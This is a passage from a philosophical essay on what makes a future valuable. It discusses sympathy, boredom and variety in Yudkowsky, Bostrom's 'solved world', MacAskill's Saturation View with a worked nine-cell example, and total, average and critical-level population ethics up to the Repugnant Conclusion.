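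A civilisation could also create a fourth future, in which the striving people are much happier and succeed more often. Supporters of all three theories would regard that as an improvement, though a hedonist would still prefer the machines.

### Whether caring is good in itself

The striving people in the second future also love each other, and it isn't obvious where love belongs in the table. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that they hope for a future of people who care about one another. Caring might be useful only because it leads to other good things, it might be part of what makes a person's own life go well, or it might have final value even when nobody's life is better for it.

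Yudkowsky's essay *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) distinguishes caring about people from understanding them. He uses "empathy" for predicting what someone will do by getting your own brain to behave like theirs, and "sympathy" for smiling when they smile and hurting when they hurt. He guesses that sympathy evolved from parents' love for their children, then spread to allies because wincing when a friend winces helps an animal keep its friends. A mind that evolved or was built differently could predict us well without empathy or sympathy, just as we can learn which levers to pull on a machine.

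We can imagine a civilisation whose members are very happy but feel no sympathy. They keep their agreements because breaking them is against their own interests, and robots look after the sick. When someone dies, the neighbours notice and go back to their game. Yudkowsky describes similar unsympathetic aliens, though he doesn't say they are happy. We might trade with such beings, but we could never be friends with them, and they wouldn't feel that anything was missing from their dealings with each other.

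If caring is only useful, the robots have replaced it and nothing is missing. A hedonist might still regret the pleasure that sympathy would have added. Suppose a piece of good news gives you 10 units of pleasure and gives each of your five friends 2. Your friends' sympathy has doubled the total. It would also double the suffering caused by bad news, so sympathy increases the balance of pleasure only when things mostly go well, and even then there may be cheaper ways to produce the same pleasure.

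If caring is part of wellbeing, each of these happy beings has a worse life than it could have had. This is an extreme form of the problem of the unwanted good, because none of them has ever wanted a friend. Parfit's compromise wouldn't help much, because it implies that they would be better off if they had friends and cared about them, but not that friendship would benefit them as they are.

Someone who thinks caring has final value can say that the civilisation lacks something even if none of its members is worse off. This is easier to accept in the case of a man who looks after his wife through years of dementia. She no longer recognises him and would be just as comfortable with a nurse. He is exhausted and miserable, and his life would have been easier and more pleasant if he had cared about her less. It's hard to believe that his devotion is good only if it benefits one of them. We might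 just be admiring his character, but for Ross that would be enough to give his devotion final value, because he counted the desire to relieve other people's suffering as a form of virtue.

Moore valued love even more highly. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he wrote that by far the most valuable things we know of are the enjoyment of beauty and the pleasures of human company. He also considered whether the other people have to be real. He imagined a universe containing one person, who spends eternity looking at beautiful scenery and talking to the most admirable companions, but the scenery and companions are all illusions. Moore judged this universe far worse than one in which they existed. Part of the loss is that there are fewer admirable people. But he also thought that the person's false beliefs were bad in themselves, and that mutual love is worth more than the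 separate value of the two people and their feelings.

Nozick's readers will know this intuition, but Moore was comparing whole universes, not asking which life would be better for the person living it. The intuition matters for the future because a rich civilisation could easily give everyone a private world full of adoring, unconscious companions. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky advises against offering people artificially perfect partners. Other minds are among the most complicated things we deal with, and he thinks making them less necessary would simplify our lives in the wrong way.

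It is still unclear whether caring counts as a good when nobody feels anything. Chalmers's Vulcans help each other because they judge it important. They have no sympathy in Yudkowsky's sense, but Ross would rate them highly, because he considered the desire to do one's duty the best motive, better than wanting to please someone. That ranking is hard to accept for love. If a friend visited you in hospital purely out of duty, you would probably be a little disappointed.

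Moore's remarks on beauty suggest a more plausible answer. He thought that appreciating a painting's beauty meant feeling something as well as seeing its beautiful qualities and knowing that they were beautiful. The same feeling would have little value by itself, and might be bad if you felt it towards something ugly. If affection is similar, a Vulcan's help is missing something important, and so is a warm glow that isn't directed at anybody. Love seems to require that a father would feel delighted or worried about his daughter in the right circumstances, as a Vulcan never would. It doesn't require a constant feeling, since he still loves her while he is asleep.

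### Futures with one thing missing

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future could have nearly everything we care about and still be almost worthless because it lacked one thing.

- A mind shares all our values except our dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind wants the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but has done none of these things.
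- A mind values everything we value except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries and nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admitted that he wasn't sure this was possible.)

Yudkowsky's conclusion requires more than an objective list of goods. At least some goods must also lose most of their value without the others, more like numbers we multiply than numbers we add. If goods added up, a future that lacked one of them would still have the value of all the rest. He doesn't claim that every good is essential in this way, only that there is more than one whose loss would be fatal.

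The examples support this to different degrees. The unconscious discoverer is persuasive to anyone who accepts the necessity claim, since C is 0. The mind with false discoveries seems worse off than a real scientist, but it's much less clear that its existence is worth almost nothing. More than half of Weijers's respondents thought the experience machine would be the better choice for Boris, and they can hardly have thought a life of illusions was worthless. The repeated experience is the most disputed example, and its force depends on what is wrong with repetition.

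*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would most reduce the value of the future. Yudkowsky thought that if aliens had evolved just these three, we might want to be friends with them. By boredom he meant wanting a steady supply of new things to learn. In his view, we don't get tired of breathing and shouldn't get tired of thinking, because thinking can take us to endlessly many different places. He objected to repeating activities that fall between these two, such as playing the same level of a video game for ever, even if a few pixels changed colour each time.

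He was also clear that other intelligent beings needn't share our kind of boredom. Any efficient agent has to explore a little before it settles on a method, but once it has found the best one, it may have no reason to try anything else. Aliens without it might all play the most exciting video game ever made, over and over, while unconscious machines looked for a better one.

Yudkowsky's other essays on what he called Fun Theory describe what a good future should contain. According to *Fun Theory* on LessWrong, the discussion site where many of his essays appear, they are meant to correct the mistake of choosing one thing that humans want and maximising it alone. "31 Laws of Fun" recommends difficult challenges without the drudgery, and lives that form a continuing story in which choices have lasting consequences. He also writes that people should be able to do things with their own minds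 and bodies, or with tools they understand, and should become stronger over time.

A hedonist could accept much of this advice. Humans enjoy challenges and get bored without new experiences, so a designer who had to please them should provide both. Some of Yudkowsky's remarks fit this hedonistic reading. He warns that people don't like to be overshadowed by vastly superior minds, but says that one solution would be to change their emotions so that it didn't bother them. If changing people's feelings solves the problem, the problem was largely how they felt. He goes beyond hedonism only where he would still object even if nobody were bothered, as he does with the endlessly repeated experience.

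The 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats the argument in a slightly weaker form. The earlier essay predicts that a future without the full set of human values would contain almost nothing of worth, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares call their galaxies of tiny blissful brains a tragedy *relative to* what we could have had. This is easier to defend, because it is true even if the tiny brains are quite valuable, provided that the alternative is far better. (They also call such futures dystopian, which suggests that they don't think the brains are worth much.)

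### Whether this is only human taste

A hedonist will say that Yudkowsky has only told us what humans like. Repetition is bad for us because it bores us, and boredom is unpleasant. But the tiny brains aren't bored, and each moment is as delightful to them as the last. It seems rather self-centred to call their existence a tragedy because we wouldn't enjoy watching it.

In *Hedonic Value* (1998), Stuart Rachels gives a more careful version of this reply. He argues that a pleasant experience is pleasant in itself, so its moral importance doesn't come from anyone's desires or attitudes. Everyone then has as much reason to promote a stranger's pleasure as their own, and the fact that a possible person would feel pleasure is a reason to create her. If he is right, our wish for variety has no bearing on how good the brains' pleasure is.

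Some readers of "In Praise of Boredom" had similar doubts. One asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or just his own, since plenty of people are content to succeed in the same way year after year. Another pointed out that many people love bowling and can play the same racing game thousands of times. A third saw no reason not to turn ourselves into pure pleasure, at least after we had finished preventing suffering elsewhere.

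Yudkowsky agrees with the hedonist that our dislike of repetition is an accident of evolution and that most possible minds wouldn't share it, but he doesn't think that makes it less important. He argues that wanting to be open-minded about strange forms of life and wanting the future to be better than the past are also human values. Anyone who wants to improve on human values needs a standard of improvement, and the only standards we have are in our own heads.

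This is a good answer to someone who thinks we can step outside human values, but an incomplete one to a hedonist who relies on the argument from direct experience. If that argument works, pleasure is more than a human taste, while the taste for novelty might be only that. If it fails, the hedonist's fondness for pleasure is as much a human taste as Yudkowsky's dislike of monotony.

The bowling enthusiasts are a more awkward problem for Yudkowsky. If value depends on what people would want after careful reflection, and some would still be happy to bowl for a million years, he can't call their future worthless just because he would rather learn new things. He could say that they would change their minds if they understood more, but nobody knows whether they would.

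### What is left to do when every problem is solved

The advice in "31 Laws of Fun" assumes that there will always be worthwhile challenges. Bostrom questions this in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world", where advanced technology and good government have dealt with scarcity, disease and conflict, and machines are better than people at every practical task. Losing our jobs would be the easier part to cope with, since many retired people and children are happy without jobs.

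The harder problem is that most of our hobbies also depend on our efforts being useful. People go running to keep fit, but in Bostrom's world a drug could do that instead. They study to learn things, but a machine might put the knowledge straight into their brains. A robot might even comfort a child better than the child's parents could. Bostrom calls this a post-instrumental condition, because nobody needs to do anything as a means to something else.

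People in such a world needn't feel bored or useless, since they could adjust their own minds to feel fascinated and purposeful all day. A hedonist would be satisfied with that, but Bostrom also asks whether their lives would be interesting and have a purpose, because a person can be fascinated by something that isn't interesting and can feel purposeful without having a purpose. Most of us would say that someone who spent ten thousand years fascinated by a paper clip had a boring life, even if she never felt bored.

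Very long lives might not stay interesting in this stricter sense. Bostrom points out that we may make our most important discoveries as small children, when we learn that objects continue to exist out of sight and that other people have minds. Nothing an adult learns in a typical decade compares with that. If a life must keep producing discoveries of that size to be interesting, our lives stop being interesting after the first few years. Perhaps a life can be good without constantly getting more interesting, as long as it contains plenty worth doing and thinking about.

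Bostrom replies to the worry about purpose that people would still have pleasure, and that their experiences could be rich and beautiful as well as pleasant. They could do things for the sake of doing them, and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in games. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits argued that in a perfect world there would be little to do except play games. A perfectionist like Hurka can readily see value in playing them, because a difficult game uses our reason and skill even if winning achieves nothing.

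Yudkowsky is less confident about challenges that people could avoid whenever they liked. "31 Laws of Fun" warns that an easy way around an obstacle makes the obstacle feel less real, even to someone who refuses to take it. A climber might enjoy the mountain less if a free helicopter hovered beside her. This seems true of some people, but plenty of walkers climb Snowdon every year even though a railway runs almost to the top.

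Other people can also give us purposes that aren't artificial. Suppose your friend wants you to sing at her wedding. A machine could sing far better, but it couldn't take your place, because she wants the singer to be you. Bostrom thinks that ties of this kind, including customs and duties to the dead, could give people real things to do even in a solved world. Yudkowsky likewise expects a good future to have few victims to rescue, but still to have friends, families and shared projects to care about. The happy, indifferent civilisation would have much more trouble finding anything that still needed doing, because its members wouldn't care whether a person or a machine did it.

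## Whether copies of the best life are worth as much as different lives

Yudkowsky's example of repetition was a single mind that replays one excellent experience for ever. A civilisation could also repeat itself by creating the same person over and over. Each copy would live her life once, without knowing that trillions of others were living the same one. None of them need be bored, so if such a future is disappointing, boredom can't be the reason.

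Philosophers disagree about what a copy is worth. In *Duplicating the Universe* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a god who judges at the end of the universe that it was good overall, and replays it. On what he calls the summative view, the replay doubles the world's goodness. On the indifference view, a true repetition that nobody remembers or learns from adds nothing. The replay also doubles the value on the total view, which adds up wellbeing, but it adds nothing on a theory that ranks worlds by average wellbeing, because the average stays the same. Yet on both the total and average theories, a civilisation that has to choose which lives to create should create copies of the best one.

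### Variety and Homogeneity

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that MacAskill published in April 2026 from work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds:

- In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives. They have different bodies, personalities, interests and accomplishments, and hardly any two are alike. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst.
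- In Homogeneity, the same number of people exist, but every one of them is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life from beginning to end.

MacAskill thinks Variety is better than Homogeneity. Most population axiologies rank Homogeneity higher because it has more total and average wellbeing. Forethought's *The Saturation View* notes that egalitarians also have to prefer Homogeneity, since everyone in it is equally well off.

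Nearly all these theories satisfy two principles. Under Pareto, one world is better than another with the same people if everyone is at least as well off in it and somebody is better off. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing. Together these principles imply that Homogeneity is better than Variety. A small version of Variety might contain a painter whose wellbeing is 8, a sailor at 9 and a mathematician at 10.

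1. Raise the painter and the sailor to 10, but let them go on painting and sailing. By Pareto, the new world is better than Variety.
2. Compare the new world with three copies of the mathematician. Each world has three people at 10, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore exactly as good as a world that is better than Variety, which makes Homogeneity better than Variety.

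The same steps work for any number of people. All the variety disappears in step 2, so Anonymity is the natural principle to give up. But MacAskill also has to restrict Pareto. If becoming mathematicians made the painter and the sailor slightly happier, Pareto would count the change as an improvement, even though everyone would now be the same. He keeps weaker versions of both principles, which apply only when the worlds being compared contain the same kinds of lives.

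Until now, nobody has had to make this choice, because attempts to make people uniform have usually also made them worse off. Digital minds could change that because they are easy to copy. Any theory that accepts both principles would then imply that we should make endless copies of the most efficient mind, which MacAskill calls the monoculture problem. Hedonium is the hedonist's version of this problem, but defenders of the preference and objective list views face it too, because the proof doesn't assume any particular account of wellbeing.

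They may be able to avoid part of this problem. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that the best-off person in Variety presumably has friends who aren't copies of her. If everyone in Homogeneity has exactly her experiences, their friends must be illusions, as in the experience machine, and anyone who thinks real friendship matters will say that the copies are worse off than she is. If the copies meet one another instead, their lives are no longer the same as hers.

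This doesn't solve the problem, because a civilisation could copy a whole community. A reader who replied to MacAskill suggested copying an improved version of the Earth, and found that much less disturbing. Another imagined a life that already included friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art, and asked what would be so bad about repeating it. Perhaps we dislike monocultures mainly because we imagine copying a life with little in it.

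### Why different lives might be better

MacAskill's first argument is a thought experiment about a moment of love or creative insight more wonderful than anything people have felt so far. A different moment would be very slightly better and take no more resources to produce, so a civilisation makes endless copies of the better moment and the first one never happens. This feels like a tremendous loss to MacAskill. He connects this intuition with the principle of plenitude, found in Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz, according to which a perfectly good God would create many kinds of worthwhile life and not just the best kind.

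A commenter on *The Saturation View*, which MacAskill posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried replacing the wonderful moments with tortures. Nobody would want to alternate the worst possible torture with a slightly milder one for the sake of variety, instead of having only the milder one. The commenter wasn't sure that we can justify valuing variety in good things but not in bad ones. This difference doesn't seem so strange, since someone can be glad that a library has many different books without being glad that a hospital has many different diseases.

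The next argument concerns variety within one life. If you could live for an extraordinarily long time, you could relive your single best experience again and again, or have many different wonderful ones. MacAskill thinks most of us would choose the different ones, even if we knew we would never get bored. Some utilitarians, including C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, have proposed judging a world by imagining that you will live every life in it. By that test, if you would want variety in one enormously long life, you should apparently also want it across the lives in a world.

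However, we tend to care about the shape of our lives as a whole, and a population of strangers on different planets doesn't have a shape in the same sense. Memory also matters. Someone who is about to have an hour of pleasure, and will remember nothing of the earlier hours, has no obvious reason to choose the second-best hour over the best. MacAskill claims only that if variety is important within a life, it should have some importance across lives, not that the two cases must be exactly alike.

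He also appeals to art and achievement. The first *David* was worth more than any of its replicas, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. Perhaps the first instance of an experience is also worth more than its repeats. But novelty isn't the only explanation for these examples. Michelangelo didn't carve the replicas, and the thousandth visitor to the Pole probably has an easier journey, by plane. The commenter who raised the torture case imagined a polar bear taking a route that no bear had taken before, and saw no value in that unless somebody could enjoy the novelty.

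Finally, MacAskill argues that valuing variety helps solve other problems in population ethics, especially the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that enough barely good lives would be better than any utopia. This is an argument for his theory as a whole, so it works only if the theory's other consequences are acceptable.

People who prefer Homogeneity can also try to explain why Variety *seems* better. One explanation is that variety is useful. People with different interests make different discoveries, and a single disease can wipe out a field of identical potatoes. We may have come to admire variety for its own sake even though it has only ever been a means to other things. Another explanation is that we don't know which life is best. We may prefer Variety just as a sensible hedge, since a civilisation that creates many kinds of life is less likely to miss the best one.

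MacAskill agrees that variety is useful and that we should sometimes hedge, but he still finds Homogeneity worse after allowing for both. His critics don't think he has really allowed for them. Another commenter on the forum argued that we can't help imagining how dull life in Homogeneity would be, and so we count the dullness twice, because people's wellbeing in the story already takes it into account. Consulting our intuitions again can't easily settle this, because both sides expect Variety to seem better. But a civilisation still learning what makes a life good should want variety on either view.

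### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill's theory sorts experiences into types by qualities other than how much wellbeing they contain, such as whether they are joyful or cosy, simple or complex, and what they are about. The types form a landscape in which similar ones lie close together. Each experience adds wellbeing at its own place in the landscape and at places nearby. As wellbeing at a place accumulates, the place's value rises towards a ceiling, and each addition makes less difference than the last.

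He compares the landscape to a colour wheel lit by many small lamps. Creating an experience puts current into the lamps around one colour. The first few such experiences make that colour much brighter, but later ones hardly change it. The value of the world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

The Forethought draft illustrates this with only nine types, arranged in a three-by-three grid. The centre is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, and the other eight cells are for stronger ones. The model has three rules:

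1. A strong experience spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. A corner type therefore reaches four cells and a type in the middle of an edge reaches six. Barely good or bad experiences reach only the centre.
2. If a cell receives *x* units of positive wellbeing in all, its brightness is φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). One unit gives a brightness of 0.5, three give 0.75, and 99 give 0.99.
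3. Negative wellbeing has a brightness of its own, which follows the same formula. The value of the world is all the positive brightness minus all the negative brightness.

Suppose red is the top left corner, purple is the middle of the top edge and turquoise is the bottom right corner. Two red experiences have wellbeing of 3 and 5, one purple experience has 6, and one turquoise experience has −4. The total red wellbeing of 8 gives 2 to each of four cells, the purple gives 1 to each of six, and the turquoise gives −1 to each of four.

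| Wellbeing received | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Four cells receive 3 positive units and two receive 1, so the positive brightness is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Four cells receive 1 negative unit, so the negative brightness is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The world is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

A monoculture can reach at most six cells, and each cell's brightness stays below 1, so its value is always below 6. If the copies are of an edge type and have *W* units of wellbeing in total, the world is worth 6*W*/(*W* + 6). With 60 units, that is about 5.45. Doubling the number of copies, which gives 120 units, raises it only to about 5.71. A varied world can light all nine cells, so its value can approach 9. With just 48 units shared equally among the eight strong types, it is worth about 7.4, more than any number of copies.

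Whether lives are copies or different matters much less in small worlds. With only 0.6 units of wellbeing, copies of an edge type are worth about 0.55 and an equal mixture of the eight strong types is worth about 0.56. MacAskill wants the full theory to behave this way too, so that it nearly agrees with the total view in ordinary cases. He suggests that its landscape would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each experience lighting only a tiny area. He also suggests that brightness might rise almost linearly until a place is close to its ceiling. Halfway to the ceiling, one formula he offers is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line.

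The first copies of a blissful person would therefore be worth almost as much as the original. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill contrasts this with what Bostrom calls Unification, the idea that two identical experiences are only one experience. If Unification is true, an exact copy of a blissful experience adds nothing, but a copy in which some background object is a different shade adds nearly as much as the original. The best future might then consist of countless lives that differ only in trivial details. On the Saturation View, exact copies and near-copies lose value at about the same rate, so trivial changes make hardly any difference to a copy's value.

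### Better for whom?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better than Variety. To get from Homogeneity to Variety, he argues, you would have to make somebody's life worse without making anybody else's better. The universe would be more varied, but nobody in it would benefit. He quotes Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that what matters is how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

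MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not that people in Variety are better off. Anyone who rules out such claims must also deny that nature, art or knowledge has value beyond what it does for people. He compares Thornley's complaint to asking, during your second-best experience, why you aren't having the best one again. The answer would be that your life as a whole is richer for having both.

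But in that case, the person who gave something up is also the one whose life is richer. In Variety, the person who loses is distinct from the "whole" that gains. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we might all be living one life. If that is true, Thornley's objection fails, but it is a large claim to accept in order to defend the value of variety.

*The Reified Referent*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops Thornley's objection. In its example, two beings live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first being has a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other world, both eat the meal. The massage and the meal feel equally good, so neither being would care which world was real, yet the Saturation View implies that the first world is better. The essay concludes that the view relies on an imaginary spectator who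 looks into both rooms and prefers to see different things.

The essay proposes testing any claim about value by restating it in terms of what some being feels. This test is very close to the experience-only claim, and the essay accepts that truth also fails the test and is therefore good only as a means. People who think the novelist's unseen success improved her life will reject the test. Thornley's own objection is harder to avoid, because even someone who believes that friendship and knowledge benefit people in ways they don't feel may see no way in which variety benefits anyone.

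The essay also discusses whether the total view needs a spectator, since nobody feels the sum of everyone's happiness. It argues that adding only counts what people feel, whereas the Saturation View discounts somebody's joy because of a relation that nobody feels. One commenter replied that adding is still a choice, because we could instead take the average or look only at the worst-off person, and no one experiences those either.

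Another commenter doubted that anybody gains when an exact copy of an experience comes into existence, because you couldn't tell from either experience which one you were having. But it would be odd if changing one pixel in somebody's field of vision suddenly doubled the value, so the commenter suggested that value might grow gradually as the experiences become more different. This leads to something like the Saturation View without a spectator. It will appeal mostly to people who already doubt that there are deep facts about who is who, since a copy with a toothache still seems to need treatment of her own.

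### Counting for less because others are like you

One reader of the draft, who has an identical twin with an eerily similar life, asked whether he matters less than other people. In practice, the twin would make almost no difference under the theory, because two people are far too few to fill a region of the landscape. MacAskill also prefers to apply the theory to experiences rather than whole lives. Applied to whole lives, he says, it would favour people with unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people were worse off and stood to gain more.

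But the objection applies again when the numbers are larger. Another reader imagined that nobody had ever eaten anything like an M&M, while vast numbers of people had already lived in perfect bliss. Giving one person the first M&M could then be better than giving infinitely many miserable people lives of that same bliss. The nine-cell model gives a similar result. Suppose a monoculture of an edge type has already given each of its six cells a million units. Adding any number of more blissful copies then increases the world's value by less than 0.000006, while a single new experience with wellbeing of only 0.01, in one of the corners farthest from the monoculture, adds about 0.005.

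The theory gives these verdicts because it isn't separable. A theory is separable if which option is better never depends on whether unaffected people exist or what their lives are like. It seems odd that we would have to study ancient Egypt, or distant aliens, before deciding what lives to create. MacAskill answers that caring about variety means caring how lives compare with each other, so anyone who values it must give up separability. Since each experience reaches only a tiny part of the landscape, the Egyptians would matter only if we were planning to create people very like them. And if trillions of perfect copies of Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be quite natural to create something else.

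Commenters on *The Saturation View* objected that critics of the total view, who reject it for what it implies about enormous populations, can hardly excuse the Saturation View on the grounds that its own strange results also require enormous populations. They added that we have no way to find out what distant aliens feel. These objections seem fair, but the reader's M&M example is about helping miserable people who already exist, whereas the choice between Variety and Homogeneity is about whom to create. One could value variety only when creating new people, but MacAskill's formula doesn't make that distinction.

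Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, says that on standard physics the universe is plausibly infinite and, if so, contains infinitely many near-duplicates of you and everything you love. He recommends celebrating this. On the simplest version of the Saturation View, though, those duplicates may already have given the world as much value as it can have, so nothing we do could make it better. The total view has a similar problem, because adding finite happiness to an infinite total doesn't change the total.

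MacAskill leans towards repairing his theory with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. Helping someone would then always improve the world, though only by an infinitely small amount in a fully lit landscape. This ranks our options correctly but still gives a rather strange account of why helping someone is good.

### Who draws the map

The verdicts depend on which experiences count as similar and how much of the landscape each region covers. MacAskill says that, for now, we can treat these "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist who chooses these structures to fit his intuitions will get the results he wants. The essay argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, as John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty*,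 and no formula can work this out in advance.

The clearest example is MacAskill's condition of low-welfare confinement, which limits how much of the landscape barely good experiences can light. Without that limit, a huge number of them could be better than any utopia, which is the result he wants to avoid. In the nine-cell model, they are confined to the centre. One forum commenter called this ad hoc, since barely good lives might well come in more varieties than excellent ones. MacAskill answers that creative insight and a sense of the sublime don't seem to exist in barely good forms, while he can't think of many experiences that exist only in barely good forms. He also thinks we can legitimately use our moral judgments to decide what counts as variety worth having.

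Most moral theories are adjusted to fit our judgments about cases, so this is legitimate, but it limits what we can learn from the theory. MacAskill infers from it that even a joyful and very diverse future might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, if all its lives grew out of human ones and left out alien or AI-like forms of life. That depends on how much of the landscape human-like lives cover. If friendship, art and love take up most of it, the same future would be close to perfect, and we can't work out from the theory how much they take up.

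He also suggests, relying less on the map, that if everyone in a future civilisation tries to live the best life for themselves, they might all choose the same one. People who cared about variety would then have to agree to live different lives, much as neighbours who all want a park have to agree to pay for it.

### When suffering saturates

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is the "cheap suffering" problem, which concerns very bad worlds. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, then once a world contains enough suffering of one kind, more of it barely lowers the world's value. In the nine-cell model, suppose that torture of an edge type has already given each of its six cells a million negative units. Any further amount of the same torture lowers the world's value by less than 0.000006, and one new experience with a positive wellbeing of 0.01 would outweigh it,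 even though the later victims would suffer just as much as the first ones did.

MacAskill could apply saturation only to good things and let suffering add up without limit. But because total goodness would be capped, a tiny chance of enough suffering would then outweigh an almost certain utopia, even if the suffering were very mild but felt by enough beings. He could instead cap total badness at a much higher level than total goodness. Some sufficiently large and varied collection of miserable lives would then still outweigh any good future, and he isn't sure whether that would be a fault.

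A similar difficulty arises within a single life. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) criticises the philosopher Ben Bramble's view that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's life. If repeated pains add nothing either, an eternity of suffering could be just as good for someone as an eternity of pleasure. If repeated pains do count, Bramble has to explain why pleasures are different. The Saturation View is milder, because a repeated experience always adds a little unless the landscape is already infinitely bright. But it also raises the question of whether to treat good and bad experiences alike.

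MacAskill's intuitions are less clear about hell than about utopia. He weakly feels that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one that repeats the worst of them, but allows that others may disagree. For them, he suggests a version of the view in which all bad experiences belong to one type, so that variety doesn't affect how bad they are. This addresses the comparison between the two hells, but if the badness of that one type has a limit, further suffering would still add very little once the total was near it.

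MacAskill replies that every theory with a floor has this problem. Suppose you don't know whether the universe is otherwise empty or already contains an enormous amount of suffering, and you think the two are equally likely. You can do nothing, or press a button that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. If the existing suffering is already close enough to the floor, the trillion lives make almost no difference, so you should press the button if you weigh outcomes by their probability. We must therefore accept that adding vast suffering can matter very little, let tiny chances of vast suffering dominate our decisions, or stop weighing outcomes by their probability. MacAskill would make the floor astronomically low, so that added suffering matters very little only after an enormous number of near-identical torments, but he admits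 that the problem remains in principle.

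## How many lives, how good, and how much suffering

The total view sets no limit on how bad or how good an outcome can be. A trillion extra suffering lives are as bad as the trillion before them, so the "cheap suffering" problem doesn't arise. Extra happy lives likewise keep adding value, so on this view a very large, happy population is one of the best things a civilisation could aim for. Other population axiologies, theories that rank outcomes with different numbers of lives at different levels of wellbeing, give much less importance to the number of lives.

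### Ten billion people or ten trillion

Suppose a civilisation can create either a small world, where 10 billion people each have a lifetime wellbeing of 100, or a crowded world, where 10 trillion people each have a wellbeing of 1. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, so lives in the crowded world are only just worth living.

On the total view, we add up everyone's wellbeing. On the average view, we divide that sum by the number of people. On the critical-level view, we subtract a fixed critical level (here 5) from each person's wellbeing before adding, so an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above that level.

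| View | Small world | Crowded world | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10¹⁰ × 100 = 10¹² | 10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ | Crowded |
| Average | 100 | 1 | Small |
| Critical level of 5 | 10¹⁰ × 95 = 9.5 × 10¹¹ | 10¹³ × (−4) = −4 × 10¹³ | Small |

Most people prefer the small world, which counts in favour of the average view, but that view gives strange results when lives are bad. Parfit imagined a world where nearly everyone's life is much worse than nothing, and where tyrants truthfully promise to torture any children slightly less than their parents. If a billion people with welfare of −100 have a billion children with welfare of −90, the average rises to −95, so the average view implies that having the children is better.

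Most specialists find it extremely implausible that adding miserable people could make a population better by raising its average welfare, according to Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023). Non-philosophers seem less sure. When Mogensen and his colleagues showed them concrete examples of such populations, participants tended to approve of the additions. When asked about the idea in the abstract, participants tended to disapprove, but only mildly, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), where 4 was neutral.

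The average also includes everyone else who has ever lived. Most beings with moral status so far have been wild animals, and many species produce vast numbers of young that die almost immediately. Mogensen thinks wild animals' lives may have been worse than nothing on average. If so, adding people with mildly miserable lives could raise the overall average.

The critical-level view has its own problem with bad lives. On this view, the crowded world is worth −4 × 10¹³, far less than an empty one, although nobody in it has a life worse than nothing. If the small world's 10 billion people were in agony, with a wellbeing of −100 each, their world would be worth 10¹⁰ × (−105), or about −10¹², so it would still rank above the crowded world. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thought the name unfair, since people who hold the view would still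 regret the agony, but he couldn't see how the view could be true.

A lower critical level makes the problem less severe. According to Plant's review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023), MacAskill favours a low but positive level, partly because he is uncertain which theory is right. That brings him close to the total view. In our example, the crowded world is better if the critical level is below about 0.9.

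Digital minds would make the choice of level more pressing. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy run by minds copied from human brains, in which most of the work is done by copies that exist for only minutes or hours. Each of those minutes could be pleasant, but a whole life of that length could hardly reach a wellbeing of 5. Mogensen points out that such an economy could look excellent on the total view and catastrophic on the critical-level view. (It also matters whether a copy that lasts an hour is a separate person or just an hour in somebody's longer life.)

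### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population of people with excellent lives, the existence of some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) imagined people who never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes". Their total happiness can still be greater than that of a smaller population with excellent lives, just as a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop can contain more milk than a smaller number of full bottles.

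Giving up the total view doesn't make the problem go away. Parfit showed this with an argument that we can put into numbers:

1. Start with 10 billion people at 100.
2. Add 10 billion people at 50, on a continent that the others will never discover. The newcomers' lives are well worth living and nobody else is affected, so it is hard to believe that the world is now worse.
3. Bring everyone to 80. Total wellbeing rises from 1.5 × 10¹² to 1.6 × 10¹², and the inequality disappears, so the world seems to have improved.

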